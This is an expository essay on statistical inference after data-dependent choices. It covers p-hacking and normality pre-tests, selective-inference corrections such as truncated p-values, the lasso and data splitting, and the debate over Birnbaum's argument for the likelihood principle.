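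But in the simulation of controlling for gender, an interaction also counts as a success. Someone who set out to show that an advertisement works and found only that it affects men and women differently would have to make a different claim. Similarly, in a study with three conditions, a difference between low and medium doses of a drug might not support the same claim as a difference between medium and high doses. A reader who cares about only one of these claims has less reason to use the simulated false-positive rates of 11.7 or 12.6 percent.

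A simulation specifies when the p-hacker stops testing, so Rubin's point that nobody knows how many tests a p-hacker would have tried on other samples does not apply. The result is exact for that stopping rule, apart from a small sampling error, but does not establish that anyone follows the rule. So 60.7 percent is not an estimate of the share of findings in psychology that are false. Surveys offer some evidence of what researchers do. According to Stefan and Schönbrodt, more than 60 percent of researchers in one survey admitted to reporting outcome measures selectively, and 38 percent admitted to deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how it affected the results. But someone who admits to a practice may have used it once or in every study.

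### Choosing a test after checking for normality

Of the practices that Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated, transforming variables is the closest to what the self-esteem researcher did. The error rate of more than 25 percent came from simulations in which a researcher could try transformations on any sample. The rate was much lower when the researcher could try them only if the data failed a test of normality.

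If the normality test uses the 5 percent level, only about one in 20 samples from a normal distribution will fail it. Suppose the researcher then finds a significant result in 25 percent of the samples that fail and 5 percent of the others. The overall rate is 6 percent because the check makes p-hacking rarer, but the rate among samples that lead to a transformation is still 25 percent.

This researcher still tried several transformations and kept one that worked. In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) studied a forking path in the strict sense, where a researcher runs only one main test on each sample. The researcher first applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality. If the data pass, the researcher compares the groups with a t test, and if they fail, with the Mann-Whitney test, a rank test.

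Rochon and colleagues drew both groups from the same distribution, with 10 to 50 people in each. They used three distributions: normal; uniform, in which all values within a range are equally likely; and exponential, in which most values are low but a few are very high. They also compared two ways of checking for normality. The researcher could test each group's scores separately and use the t test only if both groups passed, or subtract each group's average from its scores and test all the residuals together.

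To find the selection-conditional rates, they generated data until 10,000 pairs of groups had passed the normality check, then did the same for pairs that failed. They measured the overall rate on another 100,000 pairs. The table shows some of the results when the check and the main test both used the 5 percent level.

| Distribution | People per group | What the researcher checks | t test, after passing | Rank test, after failing | Overall |
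|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | Residuals together | 9.6% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| Exponential | 30 | Residuals together | 61.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Exponential | 30 | Each group | 15.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Uniform | 50 | Residuals together | 37.7% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| Uniform | 50 | Each group | 3.7% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Normal | 10 | Residuals together | 5.1% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| Normal | 10 | Each group | 4.9% | 6.9% | 5.1% |

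The overall rejection rate was between 4.7 and 5.6 percent in all 120 combinations of distribution, group size, type of check and strictness of check. Among samples that passed the check, the t test's rejection rate ranged from 3.6 to 85.9 percent. When the researcher always ran the t test without the check, it rejected between 4.4 and 5.8 percent of the time. The wide range therefore came from the check, which picked out samples unlike the population they came from, and not from the t test itself.

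With 30 people per group, exponential data almost never pass the check on residuals, so even a high error rate among the samples that pass can leave the overall rate almost unchanged. If one sample in 1,000 passed, a 61 percent error rate in those samples would add only about 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate.

In smaller samples, errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. With 10 people per group, the rates in the first row of the table imply that about a third of the exponential samples passed. The t test rejected too often among those samples and the rank test too rarely among the others, so the rejection rate averaged 5.5 percent.

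For normal data, the t test's false positive rate stayed close to 5 percent among samples that passed the normality check, as Basu's theorem predicts when the check uses residuals. With 10 people per group and a very strict standard for declaring the data non-normal (the 0.5 percent level), the rank test's false positive rate was 15.3 percent among samples that failed the check on residuals. But only about one sample in 200 failed, so the overall rate was still 5.1 percent.

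How the researcher checks normality can matter as much as the distribution. For uniform data with 50 people per group, the t test's conditional rate was ten times as high when the researcher tested the residuals together as when they tested each group separately. If a paper says only that "the data passed a test of normality", readers cannot work out the conditional rate, even if they know the population's shape.

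Checking each group separately can also distort the rank test's results. With 10 people per group, uniform data and the 0.5 percent standard, the test rejected in 23.3 percent of the samples that failed the check. Rochon and colleagues explain that a pair usually fails because one group looks extreme while the other looks ordinary, so the rank test tends to find a difference between them.

They conclude that the procedure is formally incorrect but does little harm, and that the worst one can say about it is that it is unnecessary. But in their own simulations of exponential populations, checking for normality made a real difference harder to detect, although it did not inflate the error rate. When one population had twice the average of the other, the t test detected the difference 72 percent of the time with 30 people per group. The two-stage procedure detected it only 61 percent of the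 time, because the check nearly always led to the less powerful rank test.

### Other preliminary tests

Earlier simulations had made preliminary tests look worse. In 2006, William Schucany and Tony Ng simulated one-sample t tests run after a normality check. Among exponential samples that passed the check, the error rate was far above 5 percent and rose with the sample size. Among uniform samples that passed, it was lower than the rate for a t test run without a check. These rates count only the samples that passed, so they don't contradict the reassuring overall rates that Rochon and colleagues found for two groups.

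Donald Zimmerman studied a different choice, between the ordinary t test, which assumes equal variances in both groups, and a version that does not. According to Rochon and colleagues, he concluded that choosing between them based on the sample variances neither maintains the significance level nor protects power.

Choosing a test by first checking the variances can raise the rate of false rejections even when the check's outcome is unrelated to the t test's result. Suppose one group has 20 people and the other has 60, and the scores in the smaller group have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large. The ordinary t test then rejects a true null hypothesis of equal averages about 10 percent of the time. If the check missed the difference in variances in half of all samples, independently of the t test's result, the overall rate would be about 7.5 percent.

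Choosing the test from the data does not itself raise the error rate here. A researcher who planned to use the ordinary t test regardless of the data would have a higher error rate, 10 percent, and one who always used the version for unequal variances would have a rate of about 5 percent. The simulations by Rochon and colleagues avoided this problem because both groups had the same distribution and the same number of people.

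### Which rate describes the reported test?

Rochon and colleagues regard the overall rate as the relevant one. They say the conditional rates describe an unlikely situation in which researchers keep collecting new samples until one passes the check. In practice, researchers collect one sample and choose the test based on the result of the check.

The simulation found its conditional rates by drawing repeated samples, but those rates matter even when a researcher collects only one. A reader who learns that the data passed the check and that the researcher ran a t test knows which branch of the procedure produced the p-value. If we should ignore the scale that Cox's coin did not pick, that reader may reasonably ask why the samples that failed the check should count.

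However, Cox's researcher knew the precision of each scale. People usually check for normality because they don't know the population's shape, and the conditional rate depends on that shape. The 61 percent rate applies only if the population is exponential, and a sample of that size passing the check is strong evidence that the population isn't exponential.

Suppose half the populations researchers study are normal and half are exponential. With 10 people per group, the residual check would pass about 95 percent of the normal samples and a third of the exponential ones, so about a quarter of the samples that passed would be exponential. At the rates in the table, the t test would reject a true null hypothesis in about 6 percent of all samples that passed. With 30 people per group, hardly any exponential samples would pass, and the rejection rate would be close to 5 percent.

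That calculation requires an assumption about how common each kind of population is, which the simulation cannot supply. The overall rate doesn't require that assumption, at least among these three distributions, because it is close to 5 percent for all of them. This is a practical reason to report the overall rate, but not a reason to think that it measures the strength of the evidence in a particular sample. Simulations can show how large each rate is under a stated rule and for a stated population, but they cannot determine whether the reader of one t test should average over samples that would have led to a rank test.

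## Methods that condition on how the hypothesis was selected

Many specialists in selective inference, like Kuffner and Young, would control the selection-conditional rate, which counts only the samples that would have led to the same test. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, sum up the aim as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked."

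### Correcting for a threshold

Suppose a laboratory estimates the effects of many drugs and reports a drug only if its estimated effect is more than two standard errors above zero. One drug's estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, and an ordinary one-sided test gives p = 0.006.

To correct this p-value, we start with the curve that the estimates would follow without selection, a bell curve centred on the drug's true effect. The laboratory would not have reported an estimate of 2 or less, so we cut off the curve at 2 and scale up the rest until its total area is 1. The result is a *truncated normal* distribution. The corrected p-value is the share of this distribution at or above 2.5 when the true effect is zero:

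P(Y ≥ 2.5 | Y > 2) = 0.0062 / 0.0228 = 0.27.

To find a confidence interval, we repeat the calculation with the original curve centred on other possible effects. An effect belongs in the 95 percent interval if the estimate of 2.5 falls in neither the top nor the bottom 2.5 percent of that effect's truncated curve. The table gives the results for this estimate and three others, in standard errors.

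| Estimate | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.79 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.9 to 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.6 to 6.0 |

An estimate of 4 needs little correction, because a drug with a true effect near 4 would nearly always have passed the threshold. For an estimate of 2.1, the interval extends almost 35 standard errors below zero. A very harmful drug, with a true effect of −10, would hardly ever produce an estimate above 2, but nearly all such estimates would be close to 2, so an estimate of 2.1 can't rule out a true effect of −10.

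Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that such confidence intervals have infinite expected length whenever the selection rule excludes all estimates above or below some point. Most of the intervals may still be short.

The interval is very different if the laboratory would also have reported drugs with estimates more than two standard errors below zero. For an estimate of 2.1, it is then −0.7 to 3.1, because a drug with a true effect of −10 would almost always have had a reportable negative estimate. Kivaranovic and Leeb's formula gives a maximum length of 7.9 standard errors under this rule. The estimate is the same under both rules, but the lower limit depends on what the laboratory would have done with an estimate of −3.

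The correction also discards evidence. If a drug does nothing, its estimate will exceed 2 only 2.3 percent of the time, so passing the threshold is itself evidence that the drug works. Fithian and colleagues accept this loss, and would reject the null hypothesis only if the rest of the data left them "surprised anew". By the standard measure, Fisher information, conditioning preserves about 89 percent of the information if the true effect is 4, but only about 11 percent if it is zero.

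Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a version of the correction that needs only the p-value and the selection rule. If s(x) is the probability that a researcher would report a p-value of x, the corrected p-value is

∫₀ᵖ s(x) dx / ∫₀¹ s(x) dx.

If researchers report every p-value up to 0.05 and none above it, the p-value conditional on this selection is p/0.05, where p is the reported value. A reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.6, and a reader who wants a 5 percent error rate among reported results would need a reported p-value of 0.0025 or less.

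Sood suggests using the same strict cutoff, 0.0025, for p-hacked results, because p-hackers tend to stop once they get below 0.05, which leaves their p-values bunched just under it. Whether the cutoff works depends on how the researcher searched. It works for someone who tries independent tests in turn and reports the first significant one. But if someone runs 20 independent tests and reports the smallest p-value whenever it is significant, 7.6 percent of their false positives will be at or below 0.0025.

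### Splitting the data

Researchers can avoid these calculations by choosing a hypothesis with one part of the data and testing it with the rest. This is *data splitting*, which Cox discussed in a 1975 paper. In a trial with 200 patients, the researchers might search the first 100 for a subgroup that seems to benefit, then test that subgroup among the other 100. Because the second group had no influence on the choice, an ordinary test has its usual 5 percent error rate. The researchers can explore the first half however they like, even if they couldn't write down a rule for how they chose the subgroup.

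Splitting the data works even though nobody knows what a researcher would have done with other data, but it has serious drawbacks. A one-sided test with 80 percent power on the full data has only about 55 percent power on half of it. The researchers are also more likely to choose a poor hypothesis, because they explored only half of the data. And two teams that split the same data differently may end up testing different hypotheses.

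*Data carving* recovers some of the lost power. The researchers use the first half of the data to choose a hypothesis, then test it on all the data, conditional on having chosen it. Fithian and colleagues show that carving is more powerful than splitting under general conditions. The researchers again have to specify how they made the choice. Sood applied the idea to 92 psychology studies and their replications, treating each original study as the data used for selection. Combining each pair, with a correction for publication bias in the original, gave 47 significant results, compared with 34 from the replications alone.

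Data splitting is impossible if there is only one measurement of each drug, because a drug chosen from one half of the measurements would have none in the other half. Neufeld and colleagues describe an alternative called *data thinning*, which divides each measurement in two. If the measurement is normal and has a known standard error, the researcher generates random normal noise with a standard deviation of half that standard error. They then halve the measurement, add the noise to one half and subtract it from the other. The two resulting pieces are independent, so the researcher can use one to choose a drug and the other to test it.

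### Inference after the lasso

A researcher with hundreds of possible explanatory variables may let an algorithm choose among them. One such algorithm, the *lasso*, fits a regression with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The variables that remain tend to be those that look significant in this sample, so their ordinary p-values are too small.

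Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, found a way to correct them. The data sets for which the lasso would keep the same variables and give their coefficients the same signs form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. To test one coefficient, Lee and colleagues hold fixed every part of the data that is independent of its estimate. As the estimate varies, the data move along a straight line through the polyhedron. The points where the line enters and leaves give a lower and an upper limit for the estimate. The estimate follows a normal distribution truncated at those limits, so the rest of the calculation is the same as for the drug.

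Conditioning on the signs makes the calculation easier, because without them a researcher may have to combine 1,024 polyhedra for ten variables. But Kivaranovic and Leeb prove that the intervals computed with the signs always have infinite expected length. In their simulations without the signs, the expected length was typically still infinite unless the lasso kept almost all of the variables or almost none. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (Liu, Markovic and Tibshirani, 2018) also considers conditioning only on the lasso having kept the variable of interest, which allows a wider range of data sets and so discards less information.

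Another remedy is to add random noise when choosing a hypothesis, then test it on the full data without the noise. An estimate just below the threshold might then have passed too, so the curve no longer has a sharp edge. In an example from *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a researcher picks the most promising of several candidates. The intervals from Lee and colleagues' approach were almost six times as long as those from a method with added noise. The method with noise chose nearly as well as picking the candidates with the highest scores.

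### Comparing the methods

Neufeld and colleagues compared four of these approaches using regression trees, which divide people by cutoffs such as "over 45" to find groups with different average outcomes. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 200 observations at each of three signal strengths. They used each method to find four groups and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the average outcome in each group.

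| Method | How well it found the true groups | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All the data for both steps, conditional on the groups found | Best | Very wide or infinite in some samples, especially with weak signals |
| Data splitting | Worse with less data for finding groups | Infinite if a group has no observations in the second part |
| Data thinning | About as well as splitting | Always finite, but the method requires normal data with a known spread |
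| Noise added when finding groups, all the data used for the intervals | Worse with more noise | Narrower than splitting or thinning for groups of the same quality |

All four methods reached 90 percent coverage. Ordinary intervals also reached it when the signal was strong, because nearly every sample then produces the same groups and there is hardly any selection to correct for.

Neufeld and colleagues recommend conditional guarantees, partly because of their simulation of picking the best of several candidates. When the wrong candidate won, Bonferroni intervals missed the true effect too often, and ordinary intervals always missed it, although they contained it 85.2 percent of the time overall.

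Neufeld and colleagues do not consider any one method best. They concede that conditioning can remove almost all of a test's power, and they say an overall guarantee may be more realistic in such cases. Conditioning can also restrict the analysis. When they analyzed gene activity in blood cells, the conditional method worked only with certain ways of sorting the cells into types, not the ones biologists usually use.

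### Selection and testing as one method

Goeman and Solari (2024), in *On selection and conditioning in multiple testing and selective inference*, doubt that researchers should condition on selection at all. They treat choosing hypotheses, conditioning on the choice and deciding which to reject as a single method, and judge it by the hypotheses it finally rejects. They show that for any conditional method, some method defined on the full set of possible hypotheses is at least as powerful.

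The result applies to any conditional method that rejects only hypotheses it selected and has an error rate of at most 5 percent for every set it might select, whatever the truth. For any such method, there is a method for the full set of hypotheses that has an overall error rate of at most 5 percent, rejects everything the conditional method rejects, and may reject more. The error rate can be the familywise rate, the false discovery rate or one of several others.

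The proof is that the conditional method itself meets the requirement, because if its error rate is at most 5 percent for every selection, so is its average. Goeman and Solari call the result "completely trivial" as mathematics. The harder question is when another method can reject strictly more. They prove that this is possible if, for example, the selection step sometimes selects nothing. The conditional method cannot make an error in those samples, so another method can reject more and still keep its average error rate at or below 5 percent.

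The file drawer effect, where a researcher tests only z scores beyond ±1, is a simple example. Someone who cares only about the overall error rate can keep the cutoff at 1.96 instead of raising it to 2.41. They will then also reject hypotheses with scores between the two, but this extra power comes with a weaker guarantee.

Goeman and Solari also show how to reject more hypotheses while keeping the conditional guarantee, by testing the ones that the selection step left out. In the file drawer example, their formula would reject hypotheses with absolute z scores between 0.93 and 1, because these are the most extreme of the unselected scores, but not those between 1 and 2.41. They call a similar procedure "quite a strange one". The conditional guarantee allows this because it applies separately to selected and unselected samples, even though a score of 2 is stronger evidence than a score of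 0.95.

Their case study of "winners" raises a more practical objection. A researcher tests 100 hypotheses and wants to know whether the one with the smallest p-value reflects a real effect. The conditional method divides the smallest p-value by the second smallest and rejects if the result is at most 0.05. (The same calculation gave the p-value of 0.37 for the two outcomes with scores of 1.96 and 1.5.) An unconditional method rejects if the smallest p-value is at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.0005.

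Goeman and Solari simulated up to ten real effects of three standard errors each, and the unconditional method was more likely to reject the winner's null hypothesis in every scenario. The conditional method lost power as the number of real effects increased. For example, if the two smallest p-values are 0.0001 and 0.0005, their ratio is 0.2. The conditional method then does not reject the winner's null hypothesis, despite the strong evidence against it, because the second p-value is also small. The conditional method can do better when the other p-values are large. If the other 99 are all close to 1, it rejects when the smallest is about 0.05 or less.

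Goeman and Solari attribute the loss of power to a conflict between selection and conditioning. Researchers select hypotheses to focus on the promising ones, but conditioning then discards the information that they are promising.

This argument assumes that the same analyst selects the hypotheses and tests them. Fithian and colleagues also consider selection across a whole discipline. If 1,000 laboratories each study one ineffective treatment, and run a test only when the z score is beyond ±1, about 317 will run a test. With a cutoff of 1.96, about 50 of those, or 16 percent, will report an effect. With a cutoff of 2.41, only about 16 will, or 5 percent of those that run a test. Each laboratory can use this higher cutoff without knowing how many other laboratories there are.

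Goeman and Solari accept selection-adjusted p-values without further correction if the analyst did not control the selection and would not have needed to correct for multiple tests had the same hypotheses been fixed in advance. Someone who reads one result in a journal may meet both conditions, since they did not control which results appeared there.

### Which reading do these methods support?

Conditioning on selection leaves out samples that would have led to a different question, just as Cox left out readings from the scale that the coin did not pick. Fithian and colleagues write that "experiments not performed, or parameters not selected, are irrelevant to the situation at hand". Rubin could endorse that sentence, but would still use the nominal 5 percent rate when a researcher picks a hypothesis because of its result. Fithian and colleagues would correct for the selection.

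The correction also gives Gelman and Loken some support, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. The laboratory with an estimate of 2.1 can't calculate its interval without deciding whether it would have reported an estimate of −3. But it doesn't need to know which drug it would have reported instead, or how it would have tested that drug. Calculating the selection-conditional rate requires only a way to tell which samples would have led to the same analysis, whereas Gelman and Loken's overall rate requires knowing the analysis for every possible sample.

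An unconditional method such as a Bonferroni correction works for any selection rule, but the researcher has to know how many hypotheses they might have tested. Goeman and Solari acknowledge that the set of possible hypotheses may be infinite, or unknown if the researcher explored the data freely.

These methods do not settle whether to use the selection-conditional or the overall rate, but neither approach justifies an uncorrected p-value for a hypothesis that the researcher chose because of its result. The self-esteem researcher chose the test for another reason and may not need a correction.

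Bakshi and colleagues think the right guarantee depends on the question. If drug A wins a trial and someone wants to know how well drug A works, they need a conditional guarantee. If they want to know about the winning treatment, whichever it is, an overall guarantee may be enough. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) favors the conditional kind for analyses that were not preregistered, because researchers report or act on such analyses only when the data turn out a certain way.

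Every method here except splitting and thinning requires the researcher to describe either the selection rule or the hypotheses it could have selected. Neufeld and colleagues warn that full conditioning is unlikely to suit a hypothesis that came from improvised, unrecorded exploration. A researcher who noticed a pattern in a graph and decided to test it may have had no rule. The simplest solution is to test the pattern on data they have not seen.

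## Whether conditioning leads to the likelihood principle

The corrections for selection, like the p-values they correct, depend on results that did not occur. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum published a proof that seems to show that all such results are irrelevant to the strength of evidence. One premise, taken from Cox's example of the two scales, is that we should ignore the scale the coin did not pick. The other is a rule about summarizing data that most statisticians already follow. If the proof works, anyone who ignores the unused scale must also ignore every reading the chosen scale could have given but didn't, and so can no longer use p-values or error rates to measure evidence.

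### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose someone tosses a coin and gets nine heads and three tails. Let θ be the chance of heads. The null hypothesis is that θ is 0.5, and the alternative is that the coin favours heads.

If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, the results at least this extreme are 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads, and p = 299/4096, or 0.073. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, they are 9 or more heads before that tail. This happens whenever the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, so p = 67/2048, or 0.033. The same sequence of tosses could occur under both plans, but only the second p-value is significant at the 5 percent level.

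The probability of the observed result is

- 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to toss 12 times
- 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was to stop at the third tail.

With the data fixed and θ allowed to vary, each expression is a *likelihood function*. The first is four times the second for every θ, so the two are proportional and give the same comparisons between hypotheses. Under either plan, the result is 4.8 times as probable if θ is 0.75 as if it is 0.5.

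Under the *strong likelihood principle*, two results provide the same evidence about θ if their likelihood functions are proportional, even if they come from different experiments. So the p-values 0.073 and 0.033 can't both measure the strength of the evidence. *Likelihoodists*, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios, accept the principle, and so do many Bayesians. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that stopping rules should not affect an inference unless they depend on the unknown quantity itself.

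Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, gives an example that makes the principle harder to accept. A researcher collects data until the average is 1.96 standard errors above zero, which happens at the 169th observation. Under the principle, this result provides the same evidence as an identical average from a study that planned 169 observations. But the researcher was certain to get such a result eventually, even if the true value was zero. Mayo quotes Cox's 1978 judgment that the example is enough to refute the principle.

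### Birnbaum's proof

A statistic is *sufficient* if, given its value, the probabilities of the remaining details of the data do not depend on θ. In 12 planned tosses, the number of heads is sufficient because the order of heads and tails provides no further information about the coin. Under the *sufficiency principle*, two results of the same experiment provide the same evidence if they give the same value of a sufficient statistic.

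Birnbaum's version of weak conditionality is also an equivalence. If a random device picks one of two experiments, the result is the same evidence as if the researcher had simply performed that experiment.

Let E₁ be the plan to toss 12 times and E₂ the plan to stop at the third tail. Call the result x if it comes from E₁ and y if it comes from E₂. Now imagine a mixed experiment, M, in which a lottery with even odds picks the plan. If Ev stands for the evidence that a result provides, the proof is:

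1. Ev(M, E₁ picked, x) = Ev(E₁, x), by conditionality.
2. Ev(M, E₂ picked, y) = Ev(E₂, y), by conditionality.
3. Ev(M, E₁ picked, x) = Ev(M, E₂ picked, y), by sufficiency.
4. Therefore Ev(E₁, x) = Ev(E₂, y).

The sufficiency step works because the likelihoods are proportional. Suppose we know that the tosses gave nine heads and three tails, but not which plan the lottery picked. The chance that it picked E₁ is 220/(220 + 55), or 80 percent, whatever θ is. We would therefore learn nothing more about the coin from knowing the plan, so a summary that leaves it out is sufficient.

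Birnbaum only asks us to imagine the lottery, and the same four-line argument applies to any two results with proportional likelihoods.

### Mayo's objection

The problem appears when we replace "evidence" with p-values. The p-value in the mixed experiment, averaged over the two plans, is 0.053. Mayo argues that a frequentist can get the equality in line 3 only by using this average for both results, which puts both plans in the reference set. Lines 1 and 2 require a reference set with only the plan the lottery picked, which gives 0.073 for one result and 0.033 for the other. The conclusion follows only if the terms for the mixed experiment mean the same thing throughout, and in her view they do not.

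She formulates conditionality as an instruction to replace the average with the probabilities for the known experiment, and never the reverse. She grants that imagining a lottery makes no difference to the evidence. But she argues that this is because we should ignore the lottery, so imagining one can't justify replacing 0.033 with 0.053.

If Mayo is right, someone can condition on the known experiment and still calculate error probabilities within it. Cox and Mayo had already claimed this in 2010, in a passage she quotes. Textbooks often tell frequentists that they must either refuse to condition on the scale they used or give up error probabilities, which Cox and Mayo call "a false dilemma".

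Birnbaum came to doubt his premise. In 1969 he noted that in practice people applied conditionality in only one direction, and in 1975 he wrote that stating it as an unqualified equivalence had led him to "the monster of the likelihood axiom".

### Replies to Mayo

The most critical of the responses published with her article came from the statistician Philip Dawid. In *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, Dawid (2014) agrees that the likelihood principle does not follow from an instruction to condition. But he thinks this has nothing to do with Birnbaum's argument, because Birnbaum's premise requires only that the inference be the same in two situations and does not specify which inference to make. One could satisfy that premise equally well by keeping the answer for the mixed experiment and changing the answer for the single one.

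In *Rejoinder*, Mayo (2014) replies that she uses Birnbaum's own definition, including its requirement to ignore the overall structure of the mixture. She is willing to call the result a theorem, but says that nobody can use it to establish the likelihood principle without assuming that principle.

Peña and Berger locate the disagreement more exactly, in what sufficiency applies to. Suppose a researcher actually holds the lottery and then reports 0.073 or 0.033, depending on which plan it picks. This obeys conditionality, but it violates sufficiency as Birnbaum stated it, because it treats two results with the same value of a sufficient statistic as different evidence. Birnbaum applied both principles to the conclusion that a person finally draws. Mayo avoids the violation by applying only conditionality to that conclusion and applying sufficiency to the output of a method, which is 0.053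 for both results.

Her position is coherent, but it replaces one of Birnbaum's premises rather than exposing a gap in his reasoning. Others had openly proposed such changes. In 1970 James Durbin allowed conditioning only on features that the minimal sufficient statistic retains, and in 1975 John Kalbfleisch restricted sufficiency to experiments that are not mixtures. Either restriction stops the proof. Kalbfleisch's suits an error statistician, since the plan affects how often the tosses would lead us to a wrong conclusion, even though it carries no information about θ.

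Evans (2014) accepts Mayo's reasoning but says the problem is conditionality itself. In the two-by-two grid discussed earlier, if we may condition on any ancillary statistic, the top-left outcome is the same evidence as that outcome considered within its row alone, and also as that outcome within its column alone. The row and column results must then be the same evidence as each other, although their p-values are 1/4 and 1/6. Evans says that Birnbaum's proof also assumes that we accept every equivalence we can reach by a chain of such steps, and sees no good reason for that assumption.

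If A is the same evidence as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C, and this chain is difficult to reject while still calling evidence "the same". Peña and Berger add that the grid is a problem only for the principle that allows conditioning on any ancillary statistic. Weak conditionality covers only random devices like Cox's coin, so it does not apply to the grid, but combined with sufficiency it still leads to the likelihood principle.

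In many models, a small change in θ shifts the possible observations smoothly. Fraser (2014), in *Discussion*, uses this continuity to determine what to condition on, and the resulting p-values require more than the likelihood function. He concludes that the likelihood principle does not follow from this kind of conditioning, but concedes that Mayo's problem remains without the continuity. Counts of heads and tails do not vary smoothly in this way, so his approach is less helpful for the coin example.

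### A proof without sufficiency

Gandenberger, in *A New Proof of the Likelihood Principle* (2015), wanted to avoid the restrictions that Durbin and Kalbfleisch proposed. He keeps conditionality but replaces sufficiency with a principle about experiments in stages. For example, if we know that the red regions of a spinner cover half its area, spinning it once seems to provide the same evidence about the sizes of the regions as tossing a fair coin to choose between the red half and the rest, then spinning a smaller spinner that shows only the chosen half.

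A simplified version of his construction uses the coin-tossing example. Let q be the probability of exactly nine heads in 12 tosses, and consider an experiment with these probabilities:

| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Bottom row | (1 − q)/2 | q/2 |

The right-hand cell of the top row stands for all the other results of 12 tosses. Each row has probability 1/2, so we can imagine that a fair coin picked the row. The top row is then the original experiment, and the top-left outcome is nine heads. But each column also has probability 1/2. If we imagine that a coin picked the column instead, the same outcome becomes a "yes" from a device that outputs yes with probability q and no otherwise. By conditionality, nine heads in 12 tosses is the same evidence as a "yes" from this device. A similar table connects the plan to stop at the third tail to the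 same device, so the two plans give the same evidence.

For a frequentist, the step through the device is the hardest to accept. If the coin is fair, the device outputs yes with probability 0.054, so the p-value changes from 0.073 to 0.054 when we look at the column instead of the row. Cox argued for conditioning because the researcher knew which scale had taken the reading. Here nobody picked a row or a column, and the proof depends on imagining that a coin toss determined each in turn. Gandenberger replies that a one-stage spin and a two-stage spin seem equivalent however we divide the spinner, and that seems right for the spinner. But a frequentist can reasonably answer that this intuition doesn't concern p-values.

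He also argues that Mayo's objection begs the question. Birnbaum's premises do not require calculating a p-value over either the mixed experiment or one of its parts. Only someone who already thinks that evidence depends on such calculations has to choose between them.

### What people still dispute

For finite models, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026) proved in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* that a method must obey the likelihood principle if its answer never changes when we condition on an ancillary statistic. A computer has checked the proof, so the logic is no longer in doubt. Four conditioning steps are enough to connect any two results with proportional likelihoods. Sufficiency alone does not imply the likelihood principle, and a standard type of p-value satisfies sufficiency.

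Some statisticians think that conditioning improves an inference, and that conditionality should therefore be an ordering rather than an equality, as Mayo's one-way instruction suggests. The 2024 review *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* describes a repaired form of conditionality that does not lead to the likelihood principle.

Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, questions the conclusion instead of the premises. He defines likelihood as a function of whole probability distributions. The two coin-tossing plans involve different distributions and share only the label θ, so on this definition their likelihoods can't be proportional. He compares the strong principle to treating 50 Canadian dollars as equal to 50 US dollars because the numbers match. The comparison doesn't fit the coin example very well, because the two currencies differ in value, while θ is the same coin's chance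 of heads under both plans.

Giving up conditionality altogether would also have implausible consequences. Gandenberger imagines a researcher who won his thermometer in a bet ten years ago. Without conditionality, its readings today may count as weaker evidence because he could have lost the bet and now be using a worse thermometer.

### If the theorem binds

Someone who accepts Birnbaum's premises can't say that p = 0.03 in the self-esteem study is right because the researcher ran only one test, or wrong because other data would have led to a different one. Both answers use the probability of more extreme results that did not occur, which is irrelevant to the evidence under the likelihood principle. The conditional and unconditional readings would then be two ways to calculate something that does not measure evidence.

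But the theorem concerns evidence, so a regulator or journal editor can still care how often a procedure leads to mistakes. Gandenberger himself says that frequentists may accept the likelihood principle and value their methods for other reasons. The principle also takes the statistical model as given. Taking logarithms of skewed scores changes the model, and as both Mayo and Evans point out, the principle does not forbid using other features of the data to check a model. The theorem therefore does not settle whether the self-esteem researcher should have taken logs.

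### Likelihoodists and the choice of alternative

A likelihoodist can ignore the tests that a researcher might have run, but must choose which hypotheses to compare. For the researcher who stopped when the average was 1.96 standard errors above zero, the data are 6.8 times as probable if the true value equals the observed average as they are if it is zero. Someone who always makes this comparison, and can keep collecting data, is bound to find at least that much evidence against zero eventually, even when zero is correct.

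Birnbaum gave up the likelihood principle partly because of such cases. By 1969 he accepted it only for comparing two hypotheses fixed in advance. He preferred his *confidence concept*, under which a method should seldom find strong evidence for a false hypothesis over a true one. The philosopher Ian Hacking, another early supporter, also changed his mind. *The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) quotes his 1972 remark that he could not take a log-likelihood "as an objective measure of anything".

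Fixing the alternative in advance solves much of the problem. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, study e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A likelihood ratio against a single null hypothesis is an e-value if the researcher fixes the alternative beforehand. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, whatever the stopping rule.

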